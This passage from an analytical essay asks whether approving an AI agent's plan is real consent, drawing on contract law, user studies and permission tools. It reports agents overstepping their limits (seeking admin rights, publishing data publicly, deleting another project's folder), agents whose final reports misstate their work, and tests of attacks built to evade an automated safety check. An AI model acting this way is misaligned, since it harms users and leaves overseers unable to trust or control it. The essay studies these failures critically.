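| Specialist language | In places | Often | Often | Often |

**A plan for one's own kitchen.** An agent proposes to order the cabinets, book the plumber and electrician, and pay the deposits. The owner will use this kitchen every day for fifteen years, so they will probably read the plan twice and show it to someone else. They will notice if the fridge door opens into a wall, but they may miss that the plumber has to cut off the water to the flat downstairs for a day, or that one of the deposits is non-refundable. Unread terms of service are a poor comparison for most of this plan, though perhaps a fair one for the water cut-off and the deposit.

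An office administrator has approved 199 plans for moving old folders to a new server, and every move went well. The administrator will almost certainly approve the 200th unread. This is defensible, because 199 successes put the failure rate below about 1.5% at the usual 95% confidence level. But those successes are evidence only about similar moves. A plan that sends the files to a folder outsiders can open may differ from the last one by a single word. The precedent of unread terms of service applies almost in full here, even though the administrator could change the plan at any time.

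**A 400-step plan for a ten-day project.** At ten words a step, this plan takes 16 minutes to read, which is nothing compared with ten days of work. The user has every reason to read it and may well try. What defeats them is the number of connections, since 400 steps make 79,800 pairs. Hossain and colleagues found this kind of checking hard in workflows of no more than 12 steps. People who had a full log of the agent's actions approved 10 of 40 unsafe requests when the request itself revealed the problem, and 29 of 80 when they had to connect it with something earlier. (With the screen that spelled out consequences, the figures were 7 of 40 and 22 of 80.)

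The user could ask for the plan in ten stages of 40 steps. People may like this. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's work at points along the way rather than only at the end. Later stages could also take account of what the agent had learned in earlier ones. But only 7,800 of the pairs of steps fall within a single stage. In the other 72,000, the two steps are in different stages, as when the agent deletes a backup on day two and needs it on day nine. The user is likely to give real consent to the outline but only nominal consent to many of the details, for reasons that have more to do with overload than with terms of service.

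Suppose the last third of every plan lists the same precautions, such as staying inside the project folder, making a backup first, and stopping if anything unexpected happens. Each one is worth including, and somebody probably added it after an accident. But after ten plans, the user will skip from the last real step to the approval button, leaving the part about risk unread, like terms of service. If the text one day changes to say that the disk is full and the agent will skip the backup, few people are likely to notice, just as few noticed the changed message in Bravo-Lillo and colleagues' experiment.

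### Consent to goals and consent to risks

The kitchen and the safety text suggest a more serious objection to optimism than the claim that nobody reads plans. People may read a plan to see whether it gets them what they want, but skip over its side effects, risks and effects on others. They would then have really consented to the goal, but only nominally to the risks.

Felder and colleagues' interviewees often checked whether the agent had understood their request, but not whether its proposal would work. Checking what else the proposal would do is a separate, harder task. Users know what they want before they open the plan, so they can compare the plan with that. But they have no ready-made list of the things they don't want to happen, so they have to imagine each one, which requires knowing how the spreadsheet, the server or the building works.

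Anthropic gives two examples from its own staff's use of Claude. In one, the agent was asked to set up read-only access to billing information and tried to grant a role with full administrative control. In the other, it failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check stopped both actions. Each would have given the user roughly what they wanted, so a plan that said "give the account access to billing" would satisfy a reader who was checking whether it achieved the goal.

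Side effects often fall on people who never see the plan. Jenkins and colleagues ask whose consent governs what an agent does to bystanders, but don't answer the question. The choir's members, for instance, haven't agreed to share their addresses with a new company. The treasurer can consent for the choir in some sense, but has less reason to look for harms that others will bear.

Users could reject many plans and still approve most of the dangerous ones. Suppose that of 100 plans, 40 get the user's goal wrong and another 10 get it right but have a dangerous side effect. A user who rejects 38 of the first group and one of the second has rejected 39%, the same share as Claude Code's users, but has approved nine of the ten dangerous plans. Felder and colleagues kept a more detailed record, but they had no separate category for feedback about side effects or risks, so it doesn't show how often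 users raised them. Some of the requests for tests may have been about risk.

The closest evidence is more encouraging. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 34 people approved or refused every action in the simulated day. They allowed 94% of the actions that their task required and 40% of those that went beyond it, so they were clearly paying attention to more than whether the task got done. They were also selective about the extras:

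| Action beyond the task | Approved |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% |
| Read private messages | 35% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% |

These people gave partial consent to risk, which is much more than nominal consent. But seven of the 18 actions were extras, and each extra had its own screen that plainly described the data, money or recipient involved. Each was also a separate action, so a user could find it by asking whether the task called for it. That question doesn't help with step 2 of the choir's plan, because the task does call for a clean list and the harm comes from how the agent makes it.

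### Why plans may teach people to read them

Pessimists have to explain why people voluntarily put so much effort into plans. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found that some developers who supervise coding agents concentrate their effort on planning. One had two models write competing plans, incorporate good ideas from each other's plans, and check the merged version. Another had Claude write the plan and Codex criticise it, and had them "loop till agreement". People don't put this kind of effort into the terms of a music app. In the Waypoint experiment, 14 of 16 participants said that the more demanding tool gave them more confidence about large or risky changes, even though reviewing with it took about twice as long.

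When a user reads a plan and objects to something, they get a better plan and soon see a better result, which probably makes reading the next plan seem worthwhile. With terms of service, the process stops at the first objection because the user can't get better terms. On this view, people's behaviour with terms, where reading is useless, is weak evidence of what they do when reading is useful.

Mitchell and colleagues consider a related objection, that people will adapt to agents as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise and follow in real time. This is a good reply for permission prompts and live monitoring, but it is weaker for plans, because a plan is a text that the user can evaluate before anything happens, like a page of search results. Their other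 reply, that agents are changing faster than people can adapt, is harder to dismiss. A user who has learned where one version of an agent makes mistakes may look in the wrong places when checking the next version.

The optimists' process also depends on results that the user can see. Users who catch a missing feature see the benefit, but those who catch a side effect seldom do, because the accident they prevented never happens. So people could become better at reading for goals while becoming more careless about risks. A disaster such as losing files would make them more careful, but most users will go a long time without one.

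### Two versions of the argument, and a test

The strong form of the argument from precedent is that people accept terms without reading them, so they will approve plans the same way, and their approval will always be nominal. This is hard to reconcile with a 39% rejection rate, or with users who ask for changes and get them. The argument may still apply to repetitive tasks, such as a user's two-hundredth file migration.

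In the weak form of the comparison, people stop reading the parts of a plan that resemble terms, and their consent to those parts becomes nominal. These would be the parts that are repeated, rarely matter, or don't help users get what they want, and together they include much of a plan's information about risk. The weak form fits the evidence better, but most of that evidence is indirect, because much of it comes from tasks that weren't the participants' own or from plans with no planted flaws.

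To separate the two forms, researchers could plant hidden flaws in plans for users' own work over several months. Mitchell and colleagues already suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to check whether its overseers are alert. Flaws in the goal would make the agent produce something other than what the user asked for, while flaws in the side effects would leave the goal intact but make the agent delete, reveal or change something else. The two kinds would have to be equally easy to spot, so researchers could first ask other people to look for the flaws and keep only the pairs found equally often.

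Participants would agree at the start that some plans might contain planted errors. If a participant approved one of these plans, the software would give the agent the original plan without telling the participant, so the error could do no harm. Participants would learn which plans had planted errors only at the end, because telling them sooner would train them.

Suppose 400 people each approve or reject five plans a week for 26 weeks, and one plan in 50 has a planted flaw. That makes 52,000 plans and 1,040 flaws, or 520 of each kind. Each person would see only two or three flaws in six months, too few to keep them on guard. The difference between the two detection rates would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, or somewhat more because some people would see several flaws. Monthly rates for each kind would be accurate to within about ten points, enough to show a large decline.

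| View | Flaws in the goal | Flaws in the side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Strong form | Users soon miss most of them | Users soon miss most of them |
| Weak form | Users keep catching most of them | Users miss most of them, or come to |
| Optimism | Users keep catching most of them | Users keep catching most of them |

To tell whether people noticed the flaw in a plan or rejected the plan by luck, the software could prompt for a reason at each rejection, and the researchers could compare how often each person rejected flawed plans with how often they rejected unaltered ones.

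Another comparison would test the fourth invented plan directly. A random half of the participants would see the same safety text at the end of every plan, and the others would see a precaution only when it differed from the usual ones. If the weak form is right, the first group should miss more of the flaws that researchers plant in the precautions, but do about as well as the second group on everything else.

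## What an unread approval authorises, and what protects people who do not read

Whatever such an experiment found, some people would still approve plans without reading them, and someone would have to decide what those approvals permit. Contract law has dealt with the same question about unread terms since the nineteenth century, and lawyers still disagree about how much a signature covers.

### The duty to read

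At one extreme, a signature covers the whole contract. American courts presume that people who sign have read, understood and agreed to all of it, provided they had the chance to read it and nobody defrauded them. Lawyers call this the duty to read, although people who don't read face no penalty beyond the risk of whatever the text contains.

The rule that an unread contract binds the person who agreed to it is old. *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* cites an English case, *Lewis v. Great Western Railway*, in which the court thought it absurd to argue that a railway company's form didn't bind the man who had filled it in and signed it. Courts now routinely apply the rule to online contracts, according to *The Duty to Read the Unreadable* (2019), which also reports that prominent law professors and the Chief Justice of the US Supreme Court don't read consumer contracts.

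Courts usually go by what a buyer's words and conduct would mean to a reasonable person. The best reason for this rule is that the seller relies on the agreement. As Barnett explains in *Contract is Not Promise; Contract is Consent* (2011), a seller can't see what a buyer privately intended. If private intentions decided the matter, a buyer could keep evidence of having meant something else, then hold the seller to a good bargain and escape from a bad one.

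Much of this reasoning doesn't apply to plans. An AI agent has made no bargain and loses nothing if the choir treasurer later says, "That isn't what I meant." An outsider might, such as the mailing service that has taken on a new customer. It would make sense to hold the choir to its contract with the mailing service without treating the treasurer's click as permission for everything the agent did.

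Barnett also describes an exception that fits agents well. Someone who knows what the other party actually understood can't rely on the outward meaning of that party's conduct. An agent has the treasurer's original request, so if the plan conflicts with that request, the agent often has good evidence of what the treasurer wanted.

### Blanket assent and its limits

In 1960, the American legal scholar Karl Llewellyn proposed a compromise that still shapes how courts treat standard forms. *Standard-Form Contracting in the Electronic Age* (Hillman and Rachlinski, 2002) quotes his view that customers assent to the few terms they bargained over and to the general type of transaction. They don't assent to each of the form's other clauses individually, but give blanket assent to "any not unreasonable or indecent terms" that don't undercut what they bargained for.

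Hillman and Rachlinski defend this as a kind of delegation. Just as buyers of a washing machine leave the choice of parts to the manufacturer, people who accept a form leave its details to the company, on condition that it drafts them reasonably. Hillman and Rachlinski admit that most of those details will favour the company.

Courts enforce the condition in several ways. One is to refuse to enforce a term as unconscionable, which usually means that the term is oppressive and the company obtained agreement to it unfairly, for instance by hiding it in small print. One court found it unconscionable that a computer company's form required customers with a complaint to pay $4,000 in advance for arbitration and let even those who won recover only half.

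Courts can also drop a term if the company had reason to believe that the customer would have refused the contract had they known about the term. This rule, from the American Law Institute's summary of contract law, is close to the counterfactual test for nominal consent. It is aimed at terms that are bizarre or oppressive, or that defeat the purpose of the deal.

In insurance cases, courts often ask what the customer could reasonably expect. One business had a burglary policy that covered only break-ins that left visible marks on the outside of the building. When a burglary left no such marks, the court held that the policy covered the loss anyway. The business could have read the policy's definition of burglary, but that definition was too far from what ordinary people would assume the word meant. The choir's plan has a similar gap, because "remove duplicates and anyone who has not paid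 since 2024" sounds like tidying up.

### Whether blanket assent is consent

Barnett argues in *Consenting to Form Contracts* (2002) that people who accept a form do consent to it. In his view, contracts rest on people showing that they intend to be legally bound, which they can do without knowing every term. Suppose someone tells a close friend, "Write down what you want me to do, seal it in an envelope, and I'll do it." This is certainly a promise, even if it is a rash one. But Barnett accepts that courts may examine some terms in forms more closely than they would in negotiated contracts.

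Other scholars set different limits on what an unread approval authorises. According to *What We Consent to When We Consent to Form Contracts* (Ching, 2024), their answers range from everything except the "radically unexpected" to only what the parties specifically negotiated.

In *Boilerplate* (2013), Margaret Radin argues that people who don't know they are giving up the right to sue haven't agreed to give it up, and that calling their ignorance "blanket assent" doesn't change this. Radin's political objection is that when a company's form removes the same right from millions of customers, it cancels protections that a legislature chose to give them. Radin would therefore judge a term by how important the right is, how good the consent was, and how many people the term affects.

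Both views are partly right about plans. A treasurer who thinks "I'll leave this to the agent" and clicks has done something like accepting Barnett's envelope. The treasurer has made a real decision to trust the agent, but hasn't considered the seven steps. A company that later cited the click as proof that the treasurer had accepted step 7 would be claiming too much. A second button marked "Go ahead without my review" would at least record which decision the treasurer made. Radin's objection is stronger for users who don't realise that the plan contains anything for them to decide.

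### Warning people only about bad surprises

*The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* (Ian Ayres and Alan Schwartz, 2014) proposes that we give up trying to get people to read whole contracts, because customers know many terms without reading them. People who buy a new car, for example, know that the warranty will run out. Ayres and Schwartz see the problem as "term optimism", which means expecting better terms than the contract gives, as when a homeowner wrongly assumes that an insurance policy covers floods. Sellers have a reason to correct customers who are too pessimistic, because pessimism loses them sales, but no such reason to correct optimists.

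Ayres and Schwartz propose that large sellers regularly survey customers about what they think the contract contains. Sellers could enforce any term at least as good as the median customer expected, even if they had buried it. They could enforce a worse term only if they disclosed it in a standard warning box, which would list the most important surprises first and leave out anything customers already expected. Ayres and Schwartz tried the survey on 242 Facebook users. Many terms were at least as good as users expected, but most users were too optimistic about several, including how private their "public" posts were.

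People might ignore the box. Ben-Shahar and Chilton's warning about unexpected uses of data didn't change what people revealed about themselves. But the proposal also protects people who read nothing, because an unfavourable term they wouldn't expect has no legal force if the seller leaves it out of the box.

Surveying people about plans is harder because each plan is new, but agents do some jobs thousands of times. For example, a developer could ask people who want to move a mailing list what they expect the job to involve, and then make the agent flag any step that would surprise most of them.

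### Unfair terms and later changes

European law also protects consumers whether or not they read the terms. Under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair terms, a term that the consumer couldn't negotiate isn't binding if, contrary to good faith, it heavily favours the company over the consumer. The rest of the contract usually remains binding. The directive exempts the price and the main subject of the contract from this test if the company describes them in plain language, much as Llewellyn treated the terms that people bargain over separately from the rest.

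The directive's list of terms that may be unfair includes those that let a company change the contract without a valid reason stated in the contract. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines the terms of six AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as they stood in November 2025. The companies could change the terms at any time, giving customers 30 days to accept or leave, and could change the service without notice. Pandit and colleagues consider the services' terms potentially unfair under EU law, but courts would have to decide.

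*How To Think About End-to-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025) describes companies quietly changing their terms so that they can train AI on more of their users' data. The US Federal Trade Commission has raised concerns about this practice. American courts don't always accept quiet changes. In *Douglas v. Talk America* (2007), the Ninth Circuit held that a phone company couldn't bind a customer to new terms just by posting them on its website, because customers have no duty to keep checking for changes.

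### What approving a plan should cover

Llewellyn's structure applies fairly well to plans. An approval would cover the user's stated goal, the main steps, and any reasonable details the agent has to fill in. An irreversible step, or one that would surprise the user, would need its own consent.

The approval has to cover some details that the plan doesn't mention, because plans are much shorter than the work they describe. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared the two in records of software developers working with coding agents. In sessions with an extractable plan, the median number of planned steps was six, while the median session had 59 actions. If users had to approve each of those actions separately, the plan would save them no effort.

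Steps that appear in the plan but go unread are harder cases. The theories differ on whether the treasurer's approval covers steps 2 and 7 of the choir's plan, which the treasurer did not read and which together may destroy the only record of who owes money.

| View | Does the approval cover destroying the record? |
|---|---|
| Duty to read | Yes, because the treasurer could have read both steps |
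| Barnett | Yes, unless the agent had reason to know that the treasurer would object |
| Llewellyn | No, because it undercuts the goal of collecting unpaid fees |
| Radin | No, because the treasurer didn't know about it |
| Ayres and Schwartz | Only if the agent gave a clear warning |

Llewellyn's answer seems best here because it respects what the treasurer asked for and still lets the agent proceed. But courts apply such tests after the harm, with lawyers on both sides, while an agent has to apply them before it acts, and it can't flag a surprise it hasn't noticed.

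Simple categories would be more reliable. An agent could stop and ask before any step that permanently deletes a file, spends money or sends personal data to a new company.

This needn't mean many interruptions. Of the 355,942 actions in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's records, only 1,148 matched a list of irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents, or about one for every five sessions. The list covered programmers' commands, so an agent that sends letters and makes payments would have to ask more often.

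### When an agent departs from its plan

Agents often don't do what they planned. In the 2,646 sessions where Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could compare a plan with the agent's actions, the agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of the planned steps. This doesn't seem to have led to worse work, since developers were equally likely to change or remove the code later however far the agent had departed from its plan. An agent that discovers halfway through that a step is unnecessary should skip it.

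The figure is only a rough guide to how often agents exceed what users have approved. Many of the plans were passing remarks about what the agent would do next, which users may never have formally approved. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also sorted planned steps and actions into six broad types, such as reading, writing and running commands, and compared only the types. So an agent that planned to edit one file but edited another would count as having followed its plan, though the user might care very much about the difference.

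Suppose the choir's new mailing service limits how many messages a new account can send each day, so the agent spreads the reminders over three days. The treasurer's approval covers this as a reasonable detail. If the agent skips step 5 and sends last year's letter with last year's fees, it has dropped a main step and should have asked first. If the upload fails and the agent puts the membership list on a public web page so that the mailing service can fetch it, the approval doesn't cover that at all, even though the agent is still pursuing the approved goal. An agent that could make such changes on its own authority would be like the phone company that posted new terms on its website.

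Users may not find out about these changes afterwards. The agents mentioned only about one action in eleven in their final reports, and the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work. One agent reported creating a request to merge its code, but its log contained no such action. A treasurer who approves a plan and then reads only the agent's report could easily believe the agent had followed it. Software could instead compare the plan with the log and show the user any missing or new steps.

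### Who answers for the harm

If the treasurer approves the plan without reading it and the agent destroys the records, other members will probably blame the treasurer, who clicked "Approve".

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human may absorb the blame, despite having had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish's examples include the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. In both cases, people blamed the operators, although the design of the control room or the cockpit automation had made it harder for them to respond well.

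An approval screen makes this easy because it records who clicked and when. Marotta-Wurgler similarly worried that if customers had to click "I agree", courts might assume the extra disclosure had informed them and become more lenient about abusive terms, even though hardly anyone read the terms.

Pandit and colleagues found that the AI companies' own terms also gave no assurance of quality and made users solely responsible for whether the outputs met the company's rules. If companies apply the same approach to agents, the treasurer who approves a plan without reading it will already have accepted responsibility for the results by agreeing to terms that also went unread.

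EU law puts more of the burden on the companies that build AI systems. Article 14 of the AI Act requires them to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. The design must also help them remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. The Act also requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

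Awareness of automation bias is a modest aim, since a programmer who has it can still approve fifty commands without looking. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. It also wouldn't help the choir, because moving a mailing list isn't a high-risk use.

These rules were due to apply from August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to move the date to December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and toys.

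Dividing responsibility by what each party could have prevented would be fairer. Users would answer for the goals they set and for any dangerous step the agent had clearly pointed out. The developer would answer if the agent made a change that no user would regard as a detail, or if the agent's summary left out the step that mattered. An employer who demanded more approvals than anyone could read would answer for the results. Users who bore less of the blame might read less carefully, but they would still risk losing their own files and money.

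### Narrower permissions

Limiting what each click authorises would protect users even when they don't read. Many tools ask users to allow an action either once or always. If the treasurer chooses "always" for sending email, the agent may be able to send anything to anyone. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConLeash, a system that offers choices in between, such as always allowing the agent to send files from one folder to one recipient.

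ConLeash describes each action by what it reads, where the result goes, how sensitive the data are, and what the action changes. It allows an action that stays within limits the user has already approved, and sends the user a new request if the action exceeds any of them. Users can also write rules in ordinary language, such as "never send files outside this folder to external recipients". ConLeash blocks any action it recognises as breaking such a rule, whatever else the user has allowed.

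Li and colleagues compared ConLeash with the usual permission choices in a study of 16 people, only three of whom said beforehand that they read permission prompts carefully. Participants gave a standing permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the usual choices. The permissions in ConLeash had limits, which makes the higher rate less worrying than it would normally be, and they spared participants a prompt for 41.9% of the agent's actions. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash, and the other had no preference. These results don't show whether participants chose sensible limits.

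The rules that participants wrote also worked fairly well. ConLeash enforced 45 of the 48. The other three, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague for it to enforce.

Li and colleagues also tested ConLeash on records of 50 real working sessions. Of the 1,435 actions in them, 291 went beyond what the user had already allowed. ConLeash detected 278 of these, while Claude Code's automated check detected six. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Li and colleagues used their own definition of what the user had allowed, and Anthropic designed its check to look for dangerous actions rather than unauthorised ones. But some unauthorised actions are also dangerous. In one session, an agent working on one project deleted a folder belonging to another, and the automated check didn't block it.

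Asking about all 291 actions would mean about six requests per session, compared with 29 if every action required a prompt. Six may still be enough for users to get into the habit of approving them.

### Automated review

An automated check requires even less of users. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making its check the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In October it announced that the check would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps on those plans. Enterprise customers initially had to opt in.

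When the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

The check caught far more of the planted commands than the human testers did, but it still misses some attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested it with artificial attacks designed to get past it. After Anthropic strengthened the check in response, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. The miss rate in ordinary work could be quite different, since most agents aren't trying to evade the check.

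Anthropic advises that people still review high-stakes changes themselves. This resembles Llewellyn's division because it leaves routine details to the system and important decisions to a person. But users have to recognise when the stakes are high and remember to change the setting, and someone who has stopped reading prompts may do neither.

### Actions that can be undone

Making an action reversible can protect a user who reads nothing, even if the automated check misses the problem. Consumer law already does this where there is reason to doubt people's consent. Hillman and Rachlinski mention an American rule that gives people three business days to cancel a purchase from a door-to-door seller, who may have pressured them into it.

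The choir's agent could do something similar by archiving the old spreadsheet instead of deleting it. This would take almost no effort, but it only helps if someone discovers the problem while the archive still exists. If the choir collects fees once a year, the treasurer may not notice the missing debts for eleven months, so an archive that lasts 90 days would be too short. Some steps also can't be undone, however cautious the agent is, such as sending a mistaken reminder, for which the treasurer can only apologise.

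### Consent through settings

All these protections depend on settings, which people may examine even less than plans. Users who never change a default have accepted automated review much as website visitors accept browsewrap terms by using the site. Anthropic did not change the setting for people who had set their own default. Others got a notice or, at most, a one-time question about whether to switch.

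Settings can also outlast the reason for them, as they did for the Cursor user who left deletion protection off. Claude Code's automated mode suspends the broadest standing rules that users have written, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode. A programmer who follows Anthropic's advice and turns off automated review before a risky change could therefore reactivate a forgotten rule that lets the agent run any Python program without asking.

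A shared default is at least easier to scrutinise than a private plan. Everyone on the same subscription gets the same default, so a few researchers, journalists or regulators can examine it on behalf of the rest. According to the informed-minority hypothesis, the few customers who read contracts protect the others in a similar way. That is more plausible here because the people who examine the default don't have to be customers. Li and colleagues have already done some of this by running 50 sessions through Anthropic's check and publishing what it missed, but nobody does the same for a private plan like the treasurer's.

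This doesn't help with rules that users write for themselves, which are as private as their plans. Those rules could expire after a month or at the end of the project. Developers could also borrow Ayres and Schwartz's method by asking users what they think their settings allow and warning them only where the agent can do more than they expect. A programmer who thinks they have allowed one test script, but has allowed every Python program, needs to see that rule rather than a full list of settings.
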